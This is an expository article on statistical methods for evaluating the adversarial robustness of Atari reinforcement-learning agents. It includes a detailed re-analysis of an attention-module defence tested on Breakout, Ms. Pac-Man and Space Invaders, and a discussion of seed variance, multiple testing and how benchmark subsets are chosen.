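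A bootstrap interval does not require scores to follow a bell curve. The researcher randomly draws five results from each method's original five, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the two resampled means. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, the researcher concludes that the methods differ.

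With five runs per method, this bootstrap interval is too narrow because five results rarely include a method's extreme scores, and resampling cannot add scores that never occurred. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the interval is about three-quarters as wide as the one from a t-test. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap as a test with fewer than 20 runs. When the data include many episodes per agent, the bootstrap has to draw agents first and then episodes within each agent, because drawing from one pool of episodes ignores σ(run).

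Testing several games and attacks raises the chance of a false positive. Three games and four attacks give 12 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, a useless defence would have a 46% chance of passing at least one test at the 5% level. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.004.

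### Comparing an algorithm with itself

In the best-known demonstration of variation between runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were clearly separated, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A difference due only to seeds could therefore be mistaken for an improvement in the algorithm.

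The experiment used a continuous-control task and a small network that received measurements of the body instead of pixels, so the size of the effect is little evidence of how large it would be on Atari. The experiment also reports only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five. In some of these splits the two groups will look different by chance, and one split is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

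Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference between groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah. With five runs per group, Welch's test wrongly found a difference slightly more often than the intended 5% of the time, and the bootstrap did so about 10% of the time. In *GEP-PG* (2018), they drew groups of 20 from 40 runs, and the rate of false results fell to between 0% and 5%, depending on the test and the measure of performance. A false result is therefore unlikely even with five runs per group if the researcher uses a suitable test, and judging by the averages alone is the greater danger.

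In another comparison by Henderson and colleagues, ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG on a simulated walking task with five runs of each algorithm. Even a difference this large could be due to chance, since p was 0.33 and the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −81% to 112%.

### Picking the best of several agents

Researchers who train several agents and report the best one overstate its score. Suppose ten Breakout agents are equally good, with a true mean of 209 and a standard deviation of 101 between episodes. If each plays ten episodes, the standard error of each mean is 32. The highest of the ten means is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true mean, so the "best" agent appears to score 258. With 100 episodes per agent, it would appear to score about 225. Researchers can avoid this bias by running new episodes with the chosen agent and reporting only those scores.

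Ranking agents by their highest single score is worse because, as Clary and colleagues point out, it favours agents whose scores vary a lot over agents that play well on average. Ranking by the mean has a weaker form of the same bias.

Evaluating on new episodes does not solve the problem when the agents really differ. If σ(run) is 30, the best of ten agents is on average 46 points better than a typical one. That agent may be the right one to use, but its score does not measure the training method's typical performance, and comparing it with a single baseline agent would be unfair. Selecting the best agent was common enough that *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions several codebases with a built-in search for the best seed.

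Some robustness papers report the median agent instead. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) describes high variance between agents trained with the same algorithm. It trained each kind of PPO agent 15 times and chose a median agent by its clean reward and its rewards under two less compute-intensive attacks. It then ran the two most compute-intensive attacks on that agent only. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses the median of eight training seeds and 20 episodes. Choosing the median avoids the bias towards lucky agents and saves a lot of computation, but the final result comes from one agent, so it cannot be used to estimate σ(run) under the strongest attack.

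### What attacks add to the variance

An attack changes the spread of scores as well as their mean. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced SA-DQN, also tested PPO agents on simulated robots in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). On a hopping task, the strongest attack lowered an ordinary agent's reward from 3,168±542 to 734±45, so the spread between episodes fell by more than 90%. On a walking task, an agent trained with one version of their defence went from 4,912±189 to 2,468±1,205, a sixfold increase in spread. The ordinary agent failed similarly in every episode, whereas the defended agent seems to have done well in some and badly in others. A sample size calculated from clean scores can therefore be much too large or much too small for attacked ones.

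Atari scores under attack also tend to cluster near the lowest possible score, with a few high ones. Suppose an attacked Breakout agent scores 2 points in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, for a true mean of 11.8. A ten-episode test has a 35% chance of including no high scores, which would give a measured mean of 2. A conventional 95% interval for ten episodes, centred on the true mean and using the true standard deviation of 29, would run from −6 to 30, although Breakout scores cannot be negative.

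A permutation test works better for such lopsided scores. It pools the results of both methods, assigns them to two groups in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per method there are only 20 assignments, so the two-sided p-value cannot be below 0.10, however large the difference. With five runs per method there are 252, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.008.

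Measuring clean and attacked scores on the same agents also helps. The researcher can then calculate the share of learned play that each agent retains under attack and compare methods using one share per training run. This reduces the effect of differences in overall skill between agents.

The attack itself is often random too, since PGD may begin from a random point within the perturbation budget, and some starting points lead to stronger attacks. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) accounts for this in a test where four agents navigate a small grid. It runs PGD against each policy from five random starting points, with 30 episodes per start, and reports the lowest of the five success rates. But choosing the lowest result exaggerates the attack's strength, just as choosing the best agent exaggerates a method's performance. At a true success rate of 50%, 30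 episodes give a standard error of 9 percentage points. Even if all five starts were equally strong, the lowest of five independent measurements would be about 11 points too low on average. Repeating the strongest attack on new episodes would correct this.

Attackers that learn vary even more, because each one comes from its own training run. If a researcher trains A attackers against each of S agents and averages the results, the variance of the mean becomes

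σ²(run)/S + σ²(attacker)/(S·A) + σ²(episode)/(S·A·E).

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead reports an agent's lowest reward across all the attackers trained against it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* uses about seventy attacker training runs, with different seeds and settings, to find the strongest PPO attacker. It also gives every defence the same number of attacker runs, since a defence could otherwise look better because it faced fewer attackers.

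### Does robustness itself vary between runs?

Two agents with the same clean score could still lose different amounts of it under attack. Le and Cao (2026) measured this kind of variation in image classifiers in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten networks that differed only in their seed to recognise handwritten digits. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then used a verification program to try to prove, for 100 images, that no change within a budget of ε = 0.007 could alter a network's answer. The program succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points.

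The choice of images cannot explain much of this variation between networks. All ten networks were tested on the same 100 images, and even a separate random selection for each network would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points by chance. The variation does depend on the budget. At ε = 0.006, the mean was 81.6% and the standard deviation was 22.3 points. Differences between networks shrink when the program can verify nearly all the images or almost none.

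On a second task, detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was 5 to 6 points for most budgets and 11.8 points for the largest budget. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves to see whether the same networks did well on both. For the digits, the correlation between halves was at least 0.97, so the differences between networks were real. For the Mars photographs, it was as low as 0.31, which suggests that some of the apparent differences depended on the images chosen.

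Le and Cao compare their result with 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 percentage points without confidence intervals. The comparison is a reason for caution about those improvements but does not refute them, because the ten networks had ordinary training, and methods designed to make networks easier to verify may produce more consistent results. A failed proof also does not mean that an attack exists, because the program may have reached its limit of five minutes per image.

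Evidence from agents supports the same conclusion, though less exactly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used 50 policies per task and plotted reward by percentile, which shows the weakest agents as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary PPO and their defended version at least 15 times per task and attacked every agent. Rewards under the strongest attack varied between runs, but the defended agents had a higher median and higher quartiles. Comparing many runs in this way gives much better evidence for a defence than comparing two chosen agents.

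In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robot policies trained with different seeds learned different ways of inserting a peg. Some dropped the peg above the hole and grasped it again, which worked in simulation but needed precise timing and often failed on a real robot. The experimenters chose among seeds by measuring success with noise added to the actions, which correlated well with performance on the real robot. The seeds led to differences in robustness because the policies had learned different strategies.

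Apparent differences between seeds can also be episode noise. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn by imitation, tests for this. With ten attempts per policy, two policies have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For example, 2 successes against 8 gives p = 0.02, but 1 against 6 gives p = 0.06. For one of the four methods, seeds trained on the same number of demonstrations differed no more than chance would explain. For another, they differed by more than that, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all.

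None of these measurements comes from Atari, so the typical σ(run) for the share of learned play that an agent retains on Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man or Space Invaders remains uncertain. A group that has already trained five agents per method can estimate it without training more agents by attacking all five and publishing each agent's clean and attacked scores.

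## A three-game robustness result re-analysed

Bykovets and colleagues tested a defence against attacks on an agent's observations in Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, with the Nature-CNN as the baseline. They trained agents with the PPO code in Stable-Baselines3, a public library of reinforcement learning algorithms, and added a small attention module to the network. They conclude that the module increases robustness across several environments. Under attack, their defended agents scored higher than the baselines on all three games, but none of the differences is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the scores under attack on Breakout and Space Invaders are close to those of random play.

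The University of Konstanz's repository lists the paper as a preprint and names no venue, so its status as a workshop paper is unconfirmed.

### The attention module

An attention module gives each of a layer's outputs a weight that reflects how important it seems to be. The design used here comes from Park, Woo and colleagues (2018), in *BAM*, who developed the bottleneck attention module for recognising objects in photographs. Let F be the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces. The module computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every value in F, and its output is

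F′ = F + F ⊗ M(F),

where M(F) holds the weights and ⊗ multiplies value by value.

The weights come from two branches. The channel branch averages each feature map into a single number and passes these numbers through a small network to score each map as a whole. The spatial branch scores each position on the screen. The module adds the two scores and squashes the sum to between 0 and 1. Park and colleagues observed that a module placed early in an image classifier suppressed background texture, which suggests it might also suppress an attacker's changes.

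Bykovets and colleagues placed the module after the first convolutional layer of the Nature-CNN, which produces 32 maps of 20 by 20 values. They report 1,993 additional parameters, from which we can infer some details of the design. Each branch first compresses its 32 inputs by a factor called the reduction ratio. With a ratio of 4, the parameters are as follows.

| Part of the module | Parameters |
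|---|---|
| Channel branch, 32 to 8 values | 264 |
| Channel branch, 8 to 32 values | 288 |
| Spatial branch, 32 to 8 maps | 264 |
| Spatial branch, two layers of 3×3 filters | 1,168 |
| Spatial branch, 8 maps to 1 | 9 |
| Total | 1,993 |

The total matches exactly only without the learned normalisation that Park and colleagues included. They also recommended a ratio of 16, which gave an error of 20.00% on their main image test, compared with 20.46% for a ratio of 4. The Atari module therefore seems to differ slightly from the published one.

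### Adversarial training and the recovery step

During training, the defence also gives the agent an attacked image on every tenth frame, which takes far less computation than attacking every frame. When the agent is under attack, a recovery step multiplies the layer's activations by the attention map, which shrinks activations outside the important regions towards zero.

In its ordinary form, the module cannot shrink unimportant activations, because F′ = F × (1 + M) multiplies every activation by a number between 1 and 2. The recovery step multiplies by M alone. An activation of 0.5 with a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.6 in the ordinary module and 0.1 in the recovery step.

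The paper's printed algorithm multiplies the activations by the module's output F′ instead of the attention map M, as described in the text. If F is the same in both places, the result is F² × (1 + M), or 0.3 in the example above. That version mainly shrinks small activations and enlarges big ones, whatever their position on the screen. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both versions.

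The network computes the attention map from the attacked image, so the attack can change the map too. With the filter spacing that Park and colleagues used, each spatial weight depends on an area 72 pixels wide in an image 84 pixels wide. A change in one corner can therefore alter the weights across most of the screen.

### Scores under attack

The table gives the scores under a gradient-based attack with ε = 0.05, averaged over ten episodes. If white is 1, this budget is almost 13 grey levels. For each game, the baseline score is the highest among four baselines. The last three columns come from Welch's t-test.

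| Game | Best baseline | Attention defence | Difference (95% interval) | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.5±0.9 | 6.3±6.84 | 4.8 (−0.1 to 9.7) | 2.20 | 0.054 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 504±158 | 687±242 | 183 (−11 to 377) | 2.00 | 0.063 |
| Space Invaders | 166.5±74.8 | 170.0±107.5 | 3.5 (−84 to 91) | 0.08 | 0.93 |

For Ms. Pac-Man, the standard error of the difference is √(158²/10 + 242²/10) = 91.4, and 183 / 91.4 = 2.00. The test has 15.5 degrees of freedom on Ms. Pac-Man, 9.3 on Breakout and 16.1 on Space Invaders.

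These calculations assume that ± is the standard deviation between episodes and that the ten episodes are independent. If ± is a standard error, the t values fall to 0.70, 0.63 and 0.03, all well within the range expected by chance. If the software divided by ten instead of nine when calculating the standard deviation, as NumPy does by default, the p-values for Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man rise slightly, to about 0.07 and 0.08.

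The test also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, which is doubtful for Breakout, where the defended agent's standard deviation is larger than its mean and no score can be negative. Nine episodes of about 4 points and one of about 26 would produce the published figures. Five episodes with no points and five with 13 would nearly produce them too. The defence would help a little in every episode in the first case, but fail completely in half of them in the second. The ten individual scores would distinguish these cases and allow a permutation test.

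Picking the best of four baselines for each game makes the comparison harder for the new method. If the four baselines were equally good on Ms. Pac-Man, the best would exceed their true mean by about 51 points on average. An unbiased comparison might therefore show a difference of around 234 points instead of 183.

The results from the three games are also stronger evidence together than separately. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from independent tests, gives a one-sided p of about 0.016, so it is reasonable to suspect that these defended agents really did score slightly higher under this attack. But the combined test relies on the same assumptions as the separate ones, and it does not test whether newly trained agents would do the same.

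### How much play survived the attack

The gains look smaller beside random play. The table uses the random-play scores from the *Nature* paper.

| Game | Random play | Best baseline above random | Attention defence above random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | −0.2 | 4.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 197 | 380 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 18.5 | 22 |

On Breakout, the defended agent scored over four times as much as the best baseline, but the gain is only about one extra bottom-row brick per ball. The defended agent's lead over random play is also uncertain (p ≈ 0.06). On Space Invaders, the attack removed nearly all the performance the defence could have protected. The two attacked scores have standard errors of 24 and 34 points, so neither differs measurably from random play.

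A budget this large makes such an outcome likely. Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended Breakout agent with a budget one hundredth the size, and the agent kept only 12% of its learned play.

Ms. Pac-Man was the only game on which both agents clearly retained some skill. Bykovets and colleagues' clean Nature-CNN scored close to the 1,659±145 reported in Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing MsPacmanNoFrameskip-v4*. With 1,659 as the clean score for both agents, the baseline kept 15% of its learned play and the defended agent kept 28%, but the gap between them was only 183 points, less than an agent earns for eating one ghost.

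The random-play scores may not match the emulator settings. Bykovets and colleagues name environments such as Breakout-v4, but Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* warns users to apply the library's preprocessing only to the NoFrameskip-v4 versions. Applying it to Breakout-v4 would leave 8 to 16 frames between decisions. The preprocessing also ends an episode at each lost life by default, and Bykovets and colleagues do not explain how they counted episodes. If each episode covered a single life, random play on Breakout would score about 0.3 instead of 1.7, and both scores under attack would look better by comparison.

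The clean Breakout scores must be in ordinary game points, even though the library's code clips rewards by default. With clipped rewards, the maximum score is 216, for clearing two full walls. Ten scores between 0 and 216 with a mean of 166.2 cannot have a standard deviation above 96, but the published value is 105.3.

### The cost without an attack

The clearest difference in the paper is on undisturbed Breakout, and the text does not discuss it. The Nature-CNN scored 166.2±105.3 and the attention network 59.0±15.5. Welch's test gives t = 3.19 and p ≈ 0.01, with a 95% interval of 32 to 183 points for the drop in score. This comparison stands out partly because it is the largest of several. Correcting for six tests, clean and attacked on each game, would lower the threshold to 0.008, and the result would just miss it.

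The loss of 107 points without an attack is 22 times the gain of 4.8 points under attack. If an attacker were present in a fraction x of games, the defended agent would have the higher average only when

4.8x > 107.2(1 − x),

that is, when more than 95.7% of games were under attack. The calculation assumes that the same trained agent produced the clean and attacked scores, and that the recovery step does not change its clean score.

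A weak agent can also seem to lose less. Under disturbance, the attention network's score fell from 59.0 to 6.3. It kept 8% of its margin over random play, whereas the best baseline kept none. But that 8% is 4.6 points, less than 3% of the undisturbed Nature-CNN's margin over random play.

The module may have made learning harder, or the adversarial training may have lowered the clean score, as it did for most of the defended agents in earlier studies. Training may also have stopped too soon for a network that learns more slowly. Bykovets and colleagues mention default settings, which could mean the library's general PPO settings or the ones its maintainers use for Atari, but they don't give a training length. Hugging Face lists 10 million decisions for the Ms. Pac-Man agent, a fifth of a standard Atari run.

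Beylier and colleagues used the same library, Stable-Baselines3, to train PPO agents that reached about 400 points on Breakout. The baseline's score of 166 is still ordinary for PPO, since the ten agents that Clary and colleagues trained with other code averaged 209. The attention network's score of 59 is low compared with either result.

### One network or one training run

Bykovets and colleagues do not report how many agents they trained for each network. If they trained only one, the network and the seed changed together, so a reader cannot separate their effects on the scores.

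The attention agent's clean Breakout score is lower by 107 points. With one agent per network, the variance of this difference is 1,133 from the episodes plus twice σ²(run), the variance between training runs. If σ(run) were 31 points, the standard error would rise from 34 to 55, and the difference would no longer be significant. The lower score is therefore good evidence about this particular attention agent but weaker evidence about attention modules in general.

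Training runs can differ even more under attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) lists separate scores for three runs of an adversarially trained DQN agent on Road Runner. The table shows the results for an attack budget of ten grey levels, slightly less than in the attention experiment. RI-FGSM is a version of FGSM, and "multi-T" RI-FGSM is a stronger variant.

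| Training run | RI-FGSM | RI-FGSM, multi-T | 30-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,750 | 5,860 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 14,235 | 11,555 | 15 |
| 3 | 23,715 | 12,940 | 10 |

Under the multi-T attack, the third run scored more than twice as much as the first. The published ± values of 812 and 1,141 for the first two runs are too small to explain the gap of 5,695 between them. At five grey levels, the same three runs scored 44,035, 41,160 and 38,025, so they differed much less where the defence still worked.

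The ranking of the runs also depends on the attack. The third run did best under both forms of RI-FGSM and worst under PGD, scoring 10 points. Someone who trained one agent and tried one attack could have reported either almost complete failure or a score of over 23,000 for the same method.

### How often the original action returned

Bykovets and colleagues also measured action recovery, which is how often an agent under attack takes the same action it would have taken on the clean image. These rates are better evidence about the recovery step than the game scores are.

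One reason is that comparing decisions provides more data than comparing scores. Ten episodes give ten scores, but they give 3,000 comparisons if each episode lasts 300 decisions. At a recovery rate of 50%, the standard error would be 0.9 percentage points if the decisions were independent. They are not, because the screen changes little between successive decisions. Even if only one decision in ten counted as new information, the standard error would be about 3 points.

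The comparison is also paired, since both actions come from the same network in the same situation, so luck in the game and differences in skill have little effect on it. A recovery rate can also show a partial effect when the score is near that of random play. For example, a defence may raise the share of decisions in which the agent recovers the right action from 40% to 60%, even if the agent loses every ball on Breakout in both cases.

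Some actions match by chance, however. Suppose an agent does nothing in 70% of decisions and takes each of the three other Breakout actions in 10%. Two unrelated choices with these frequencies agree 52% of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). To allow for this, one can calculate

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

An observed rate of 60% then becomes 17%. An agent that always takes the same action would recover that action every time and still play badly. If PPO samples its actions, it can choose different ones for the same clean image. Comparing the most probable actions avoids this problem.

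A high recovery rate therefore supports the claim that the recovery step counteracts this attack's effect on the network. It does not show that the agent plays well, since a few wrong actions at critical moments can lose the game. The rate also applies only to the agents that Bykovets and colleagues trained.

### The authors' caveats and later work

Bykovets and colleagues describe their results as initial and the module as a potential tool. They acknowledge that their attack did not take the defence into account and that they did not compare the defence with others.

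The more serious limitation is that the attacker doesn't know about the recovery step. The attack is computed on the network without that step, so it targets activations that the step then shrinks. An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through the recovery step too. This needs no special technique, because the step only multiplies the activations by smoothly varying weights. The attacker could even target the attention map and lower its weights around the ball.

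There appears to be no published follow-up or independent replication. Bykovets's next paper, *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), is about a different problem. By 2025, according to dblp's publication list, Yannick Metz was working on learning rewards from several kinds of human feedback.

### A design that would test the claim

A better experiment would separate the effects of the attention module, the adversarial training and the recovery step. It would need only four kinds of agent, because the recovery step can be switched on and off after training.

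| Network | Adversarial training | Recovery step during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | No | None |
| Nature-CNN | Yes | None |
| Nature-CNN with attention | No | Off, on, and on with a shuffled map |
| Nature-CNN with attention | Yes | Off, on, and on with a shuffled map |

The shuffled map has the same weights as the real map, but in the wrong places. If it protects the agent equally well, the benefit comes from shrinking the activations overall, not from attention to the right regions.

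Ten training runs of each kind on each game make 120 runs. At 10 million decisions per run, that is 4.8 billion frames, or about nine days of emulation on one processor, plus the time for learning and for the training attacks. Ten runs per kind would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations between runs. If the share of learned play retained had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs, the detectable difference would be 12.5 points.

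Every agent should then play at least 100 full games without an attack and at least 100 at each of several attack budgets, from a quarter of a grey level upwards. The smaller budgets matter most, because they leave the agents some skill for a defence to protect. One very large budget should reduce every agent to about random play, which checks that the attack works. The attacks should include many-step PGD, with gradients computed through the recovery step, and a learned attacker such as PA-AD, given the same amount of training against every agent. Testing with random noise at the same budgets would separate resistance to attack from tolerance of noise. The experimenters should also measure random play in the same environment.

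The experimenters should choose one budget and one main comparison before looking at the results. The obvious comparison is between the attention network with recovery and the plain Nature-CNN, both with adversarial training, under the attack that lowers each method's mean score the most. Each training run would contribute one number to a permutation test, and with three games the significance threshold would be 0.017 for each game.

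That number could be the share of learned play retained, but the attacked score has to count too. On Breakout, an attention agent that kept half of its learned play from a clean score of 59 would average 30 points under attack, while a plain agent that kept 30% from a clean score of 166 would average 51. The claim would hold on a game if the attention agents did better on both measures and the experiment could rule out a drop in clean score larger than a limit set in advance, say 10%.

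## From three games to a general claim

If a well-designed experiment shows that a defence helps on Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, researchers often conclude that the defence makes agents more robust in general. This conclusion extends the result from three games to every other Atari game, and sometimes to tasks that are not games.

### Three wins out of three

The inference is easiest to justify if the three games are a random sample of the games the claim covers and it is clear which method won on each. If the defence beats the baseline on a share p of those games, its chance of winning on three chosen at random is about p³. A useless defence that comes out ahead on half of the games by luck has p = 0.5, so its chance of three wins is 0.125, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

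Setting p³ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.37, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p. Three wins out of three are therefore compatible with a defence that helps on only 37% of games and has no effect or does harm on the rest.

| Games tested, all won | Chance if the defence is useless | Lower bound on the share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 37% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 55% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 74% |
| 29 | 1 in 537 million | 90% |

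If the claim covers only the standard suite of 57 Atari games, the bound rises slightly to 22 games (39%), because three of the 57 are already known wins.

Selective reporting makes three wins much weaker evidence. If a group tries a useless defence on seven games, it has a 77% chance of at least three wins and could publish only those.

Counting wins also leaves out their size. Suppose a defence raises the share of learned play that an agent retains by 10, 20 and 30 percentage points on the three games. The average gain is 20 points, but the 95% interval for the average over all games runs from −5 to 45, because three values give a very imprecise estimate of how much the gain varies between games. This interval also doesn't account for the variation between training runs within each game. In the BARReL results, the "win" on Space Invaders was a difference of 3.5 points, far too small to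 distinguish from chance.

### Why the games are not a random sample

Researchers rarely draw their games at random. They usually choose games that earlier papers used or that have trained agents available. *MHWA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn many games at once, reuses a six-game subset from an earlier paper because it offers a balanced mix of difficulty levels and numbers of actions. However, the paper labels three of the games easy, three medium and none hard. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that process images and text, selects 20 games by stated criteria such as how much they depend on perceiving motion. But it compares the models with specialised game-playing agents on only 16 of them, because no public trained agents were available for the other four.

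Research on adversarial attacks has its own usual set of games. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) tests on Pong, Freeway, Road Runner and Bank Heist, the same four games as in the main results for SA-DQN and RADIAL. Using the same games makes defences comparable, but a weakness that these games do not expose can go unnoticed from one paper to the next.

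Some papers give a reason for choosing each game. *Endpoint Replay* (2026), a study of how agents store past experience, includes Breakout for its smooth score changes, Ms. Pac-Man for its unpredictable ghosts, and Space Invaders for its irreversible changes and "large, sparse rewards". Choosing games for such reasons is better than choosing them out of habit, but it does not produce a random sample. It is also debatable whether rewards in Space Invaders are sparse, since an agent that moves and shoots at random scores about 148 points.

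All three games give frequent rewards compared with Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall!, where an agent must complete a long series of correct actions before it earns anything. An agent that makes occasional mistakes under attack can still collect many points in Ms. Pac-Man, while a single mistake during a long series could lose it the whole reward. A defence that prevents most wrong actions might therefore look good on these three games and fail on games with rare rewards.

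The three games also run on the same console. They have the same screen size and a similar set of joystick actions, and most researchers shrink the images to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale. The results alone cannot show whether a defence depends on any of these shared features.

The choice of games can even change which algorithm ranks higher. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, with five seeds per game, and found that their ranking could change dramatically between subsets. Language benchmarks have the same problem. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) recalculated the rankings of language models on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Of 70 subsets of the same size, almost 60 gave different orders for the top three models.

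Even when the better method also wins on a subset of games, its advantage there can differ in size from its advantage over the full suite. The Hadamax encoder of Kooi and colleagues raised the median over the full suite by 80%, but it helped much less on Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

### Summarising results over many games

Testing on more games requires a way to combine the scores. The mean uses every score, but one game can dominate it. Toromanoff and colleagues calculated the human-normalised scores of human world records on 58 games. The mean was about 99,300% and the median about 4,400%.

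The median is not affected by extreme scores, but it also leaves out much of the useful information. DQN's normalised scores are 1,327% on Breakout, 122% on Space Invaders and 13% on Ms. Pac-Man, so its median is 122%. The median would not change if an attack halved the Breakout score and reduced the Ms. Pac-Man score to zero.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the mean and the median. To calculate it, the researcher pools the normalised scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* because extreme scores distort it less than they distort the mean, and because it needs fewer runs than the median.

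With only three games, most of the scores that the IQM averages come from the game with the middle score. Suppose four DQN agents play each game, and each gets the score given above for that game. Of the 12 scores, the IQM discards three from Breakout and three from Ms. Pac-Man and keeps all four from Space Invaders. The result is (4 × 122 + 13 + 1,327) / 6, or 305%.

The IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, which can hide the failures a robustness test should reveal. For example, if one defence retains 80% of learned play on 15 games and none on five others, while another retains 75% on all 20, their IQMs with one run per game are 80% and 75%. The first defence scores higher even though it fails completely on a quarter of the games. The means are 60% and 75%. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) make the same point about clean scores in *Position*. They argue that anyone looking for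 algorithms that work reliably on every problem needs a measure that includes the lowest scores.

A performance profile avoids reducing the results to one number. For M games with N runs each, it plots

F(τ) = (number of runs with a normalised score above τ) / (M·N)

against the threshold τ. With one run per game, DQN's profile on the three games is 100% at τ = 10%, 67% at τ = 100% and 33% at τ = 1,000%. If one method's curve is never below another's, it does at least as well at every threshold. More often the curves cross. Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN, a relative of C51, seemed better than Rainbow above a normalised score of 200% but worse below it. In a robustness test, τ could be the share of learned play retained, and the left end of the curve would show how often a defence fails almost completely.

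Agarwal and colleagues also recommend two narrower measures. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 100%, with no credit for exceeding it. The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other on the same game, by any margin, averaged over games.

A stratified bootstrap shows how much any of these summaries could change with new training runs. It resamples the runs of each game separately, so every game keeps its weight, and then recalculates the summary over all games. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) does this 50,000 times with three runs per game.

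Resampling the scores many times does not make up for having few runs, because three games with three runs each allow only 1,000 different combinations of scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals are too narrow with three runs per game, even on a benchmark of 26 games, and work well with about ten or more runs per game.

The procedure also keeps the games fixed, so its interval describes what would happen if someone retrained the agents on the same games, not on other games. A researcher could resample the games as well, but with three games, one resample in nine would consist of a single game repeated three times.

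### A case study with 100 runs per game

Agarwal and colleagues examined how reliable published comparisons are by retraining five algorithms on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent learns from only 100,000 decisions per game, or roughly two hours of play. They did 100 training runs per algorithm on each game, 13,000 in all, whereas most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. They tested each trained agent for 100 episodes, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

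The median score varied so much between small sets of runs that it could rank two algorithms in the wrong order. Published scores had placed the algorithm OTR above DER, but the full data suggested that DER may be better. The median was also biased with few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03 on average, on a scale where human play is 1. This was more than a third of SPR's average improvement over a competitor.

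Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with an artificial copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. They needed considerably fewer with the IQM. When they compared SPR with itself, the two medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs each.

Part of the apparent progress came from inconsistent scoring. The paper on CURL, another of the five algorithms, reported the best score reached during training instead of the final one. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

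The same problems appear in the longer benchmark of 200 million frames. Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed results for 55 games and found that the intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow overlapped, although the M-IQN paper had claimed a better median. The ranking of the algorithms also depended on the summary statistic. M-IQN's score of more than 5,000% on James Bond adds at least 91 percentage points to its mean over the 55 games.

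These results concern clean scores, and the short training in Atari 100k makes runs vary more than they might after longer training. Still, five runs per game could give the wrong ranking even with 26 games, which is a reason for caution about a three-game test.

### Atari-5 and what a good subset predicts

Aitchison and colleagues chose the five games of Atari-5 using published scores for 62 algorithms, each with results on at least 40 of the 57 games. To stop a few huge scores from dominating, they converted each normalised score x to log₁₀(1 + x), counting negative scores as zero. For each of the about 3.8 million possible sets of five games, they fitted a weighted sum of the five converted scores to predict an algorithm's median score over the full suite. They chose the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fit.

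The table compares Atari-5 with other sets. R² is the share of the variation in log medians between algorithms that the prediction explains.

| Set | Games | R² | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 | Name This Game | 0.864 | 27% |
| Atari-3 | Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix | 0.976 | 14% |
| Atari-5 | The three above, Double Dunk, Q*bert | 0.984 | 10% |
| Validation set | Assault, Ms. Pac-Man, Yars' Revenge | 0.952 | 17% |
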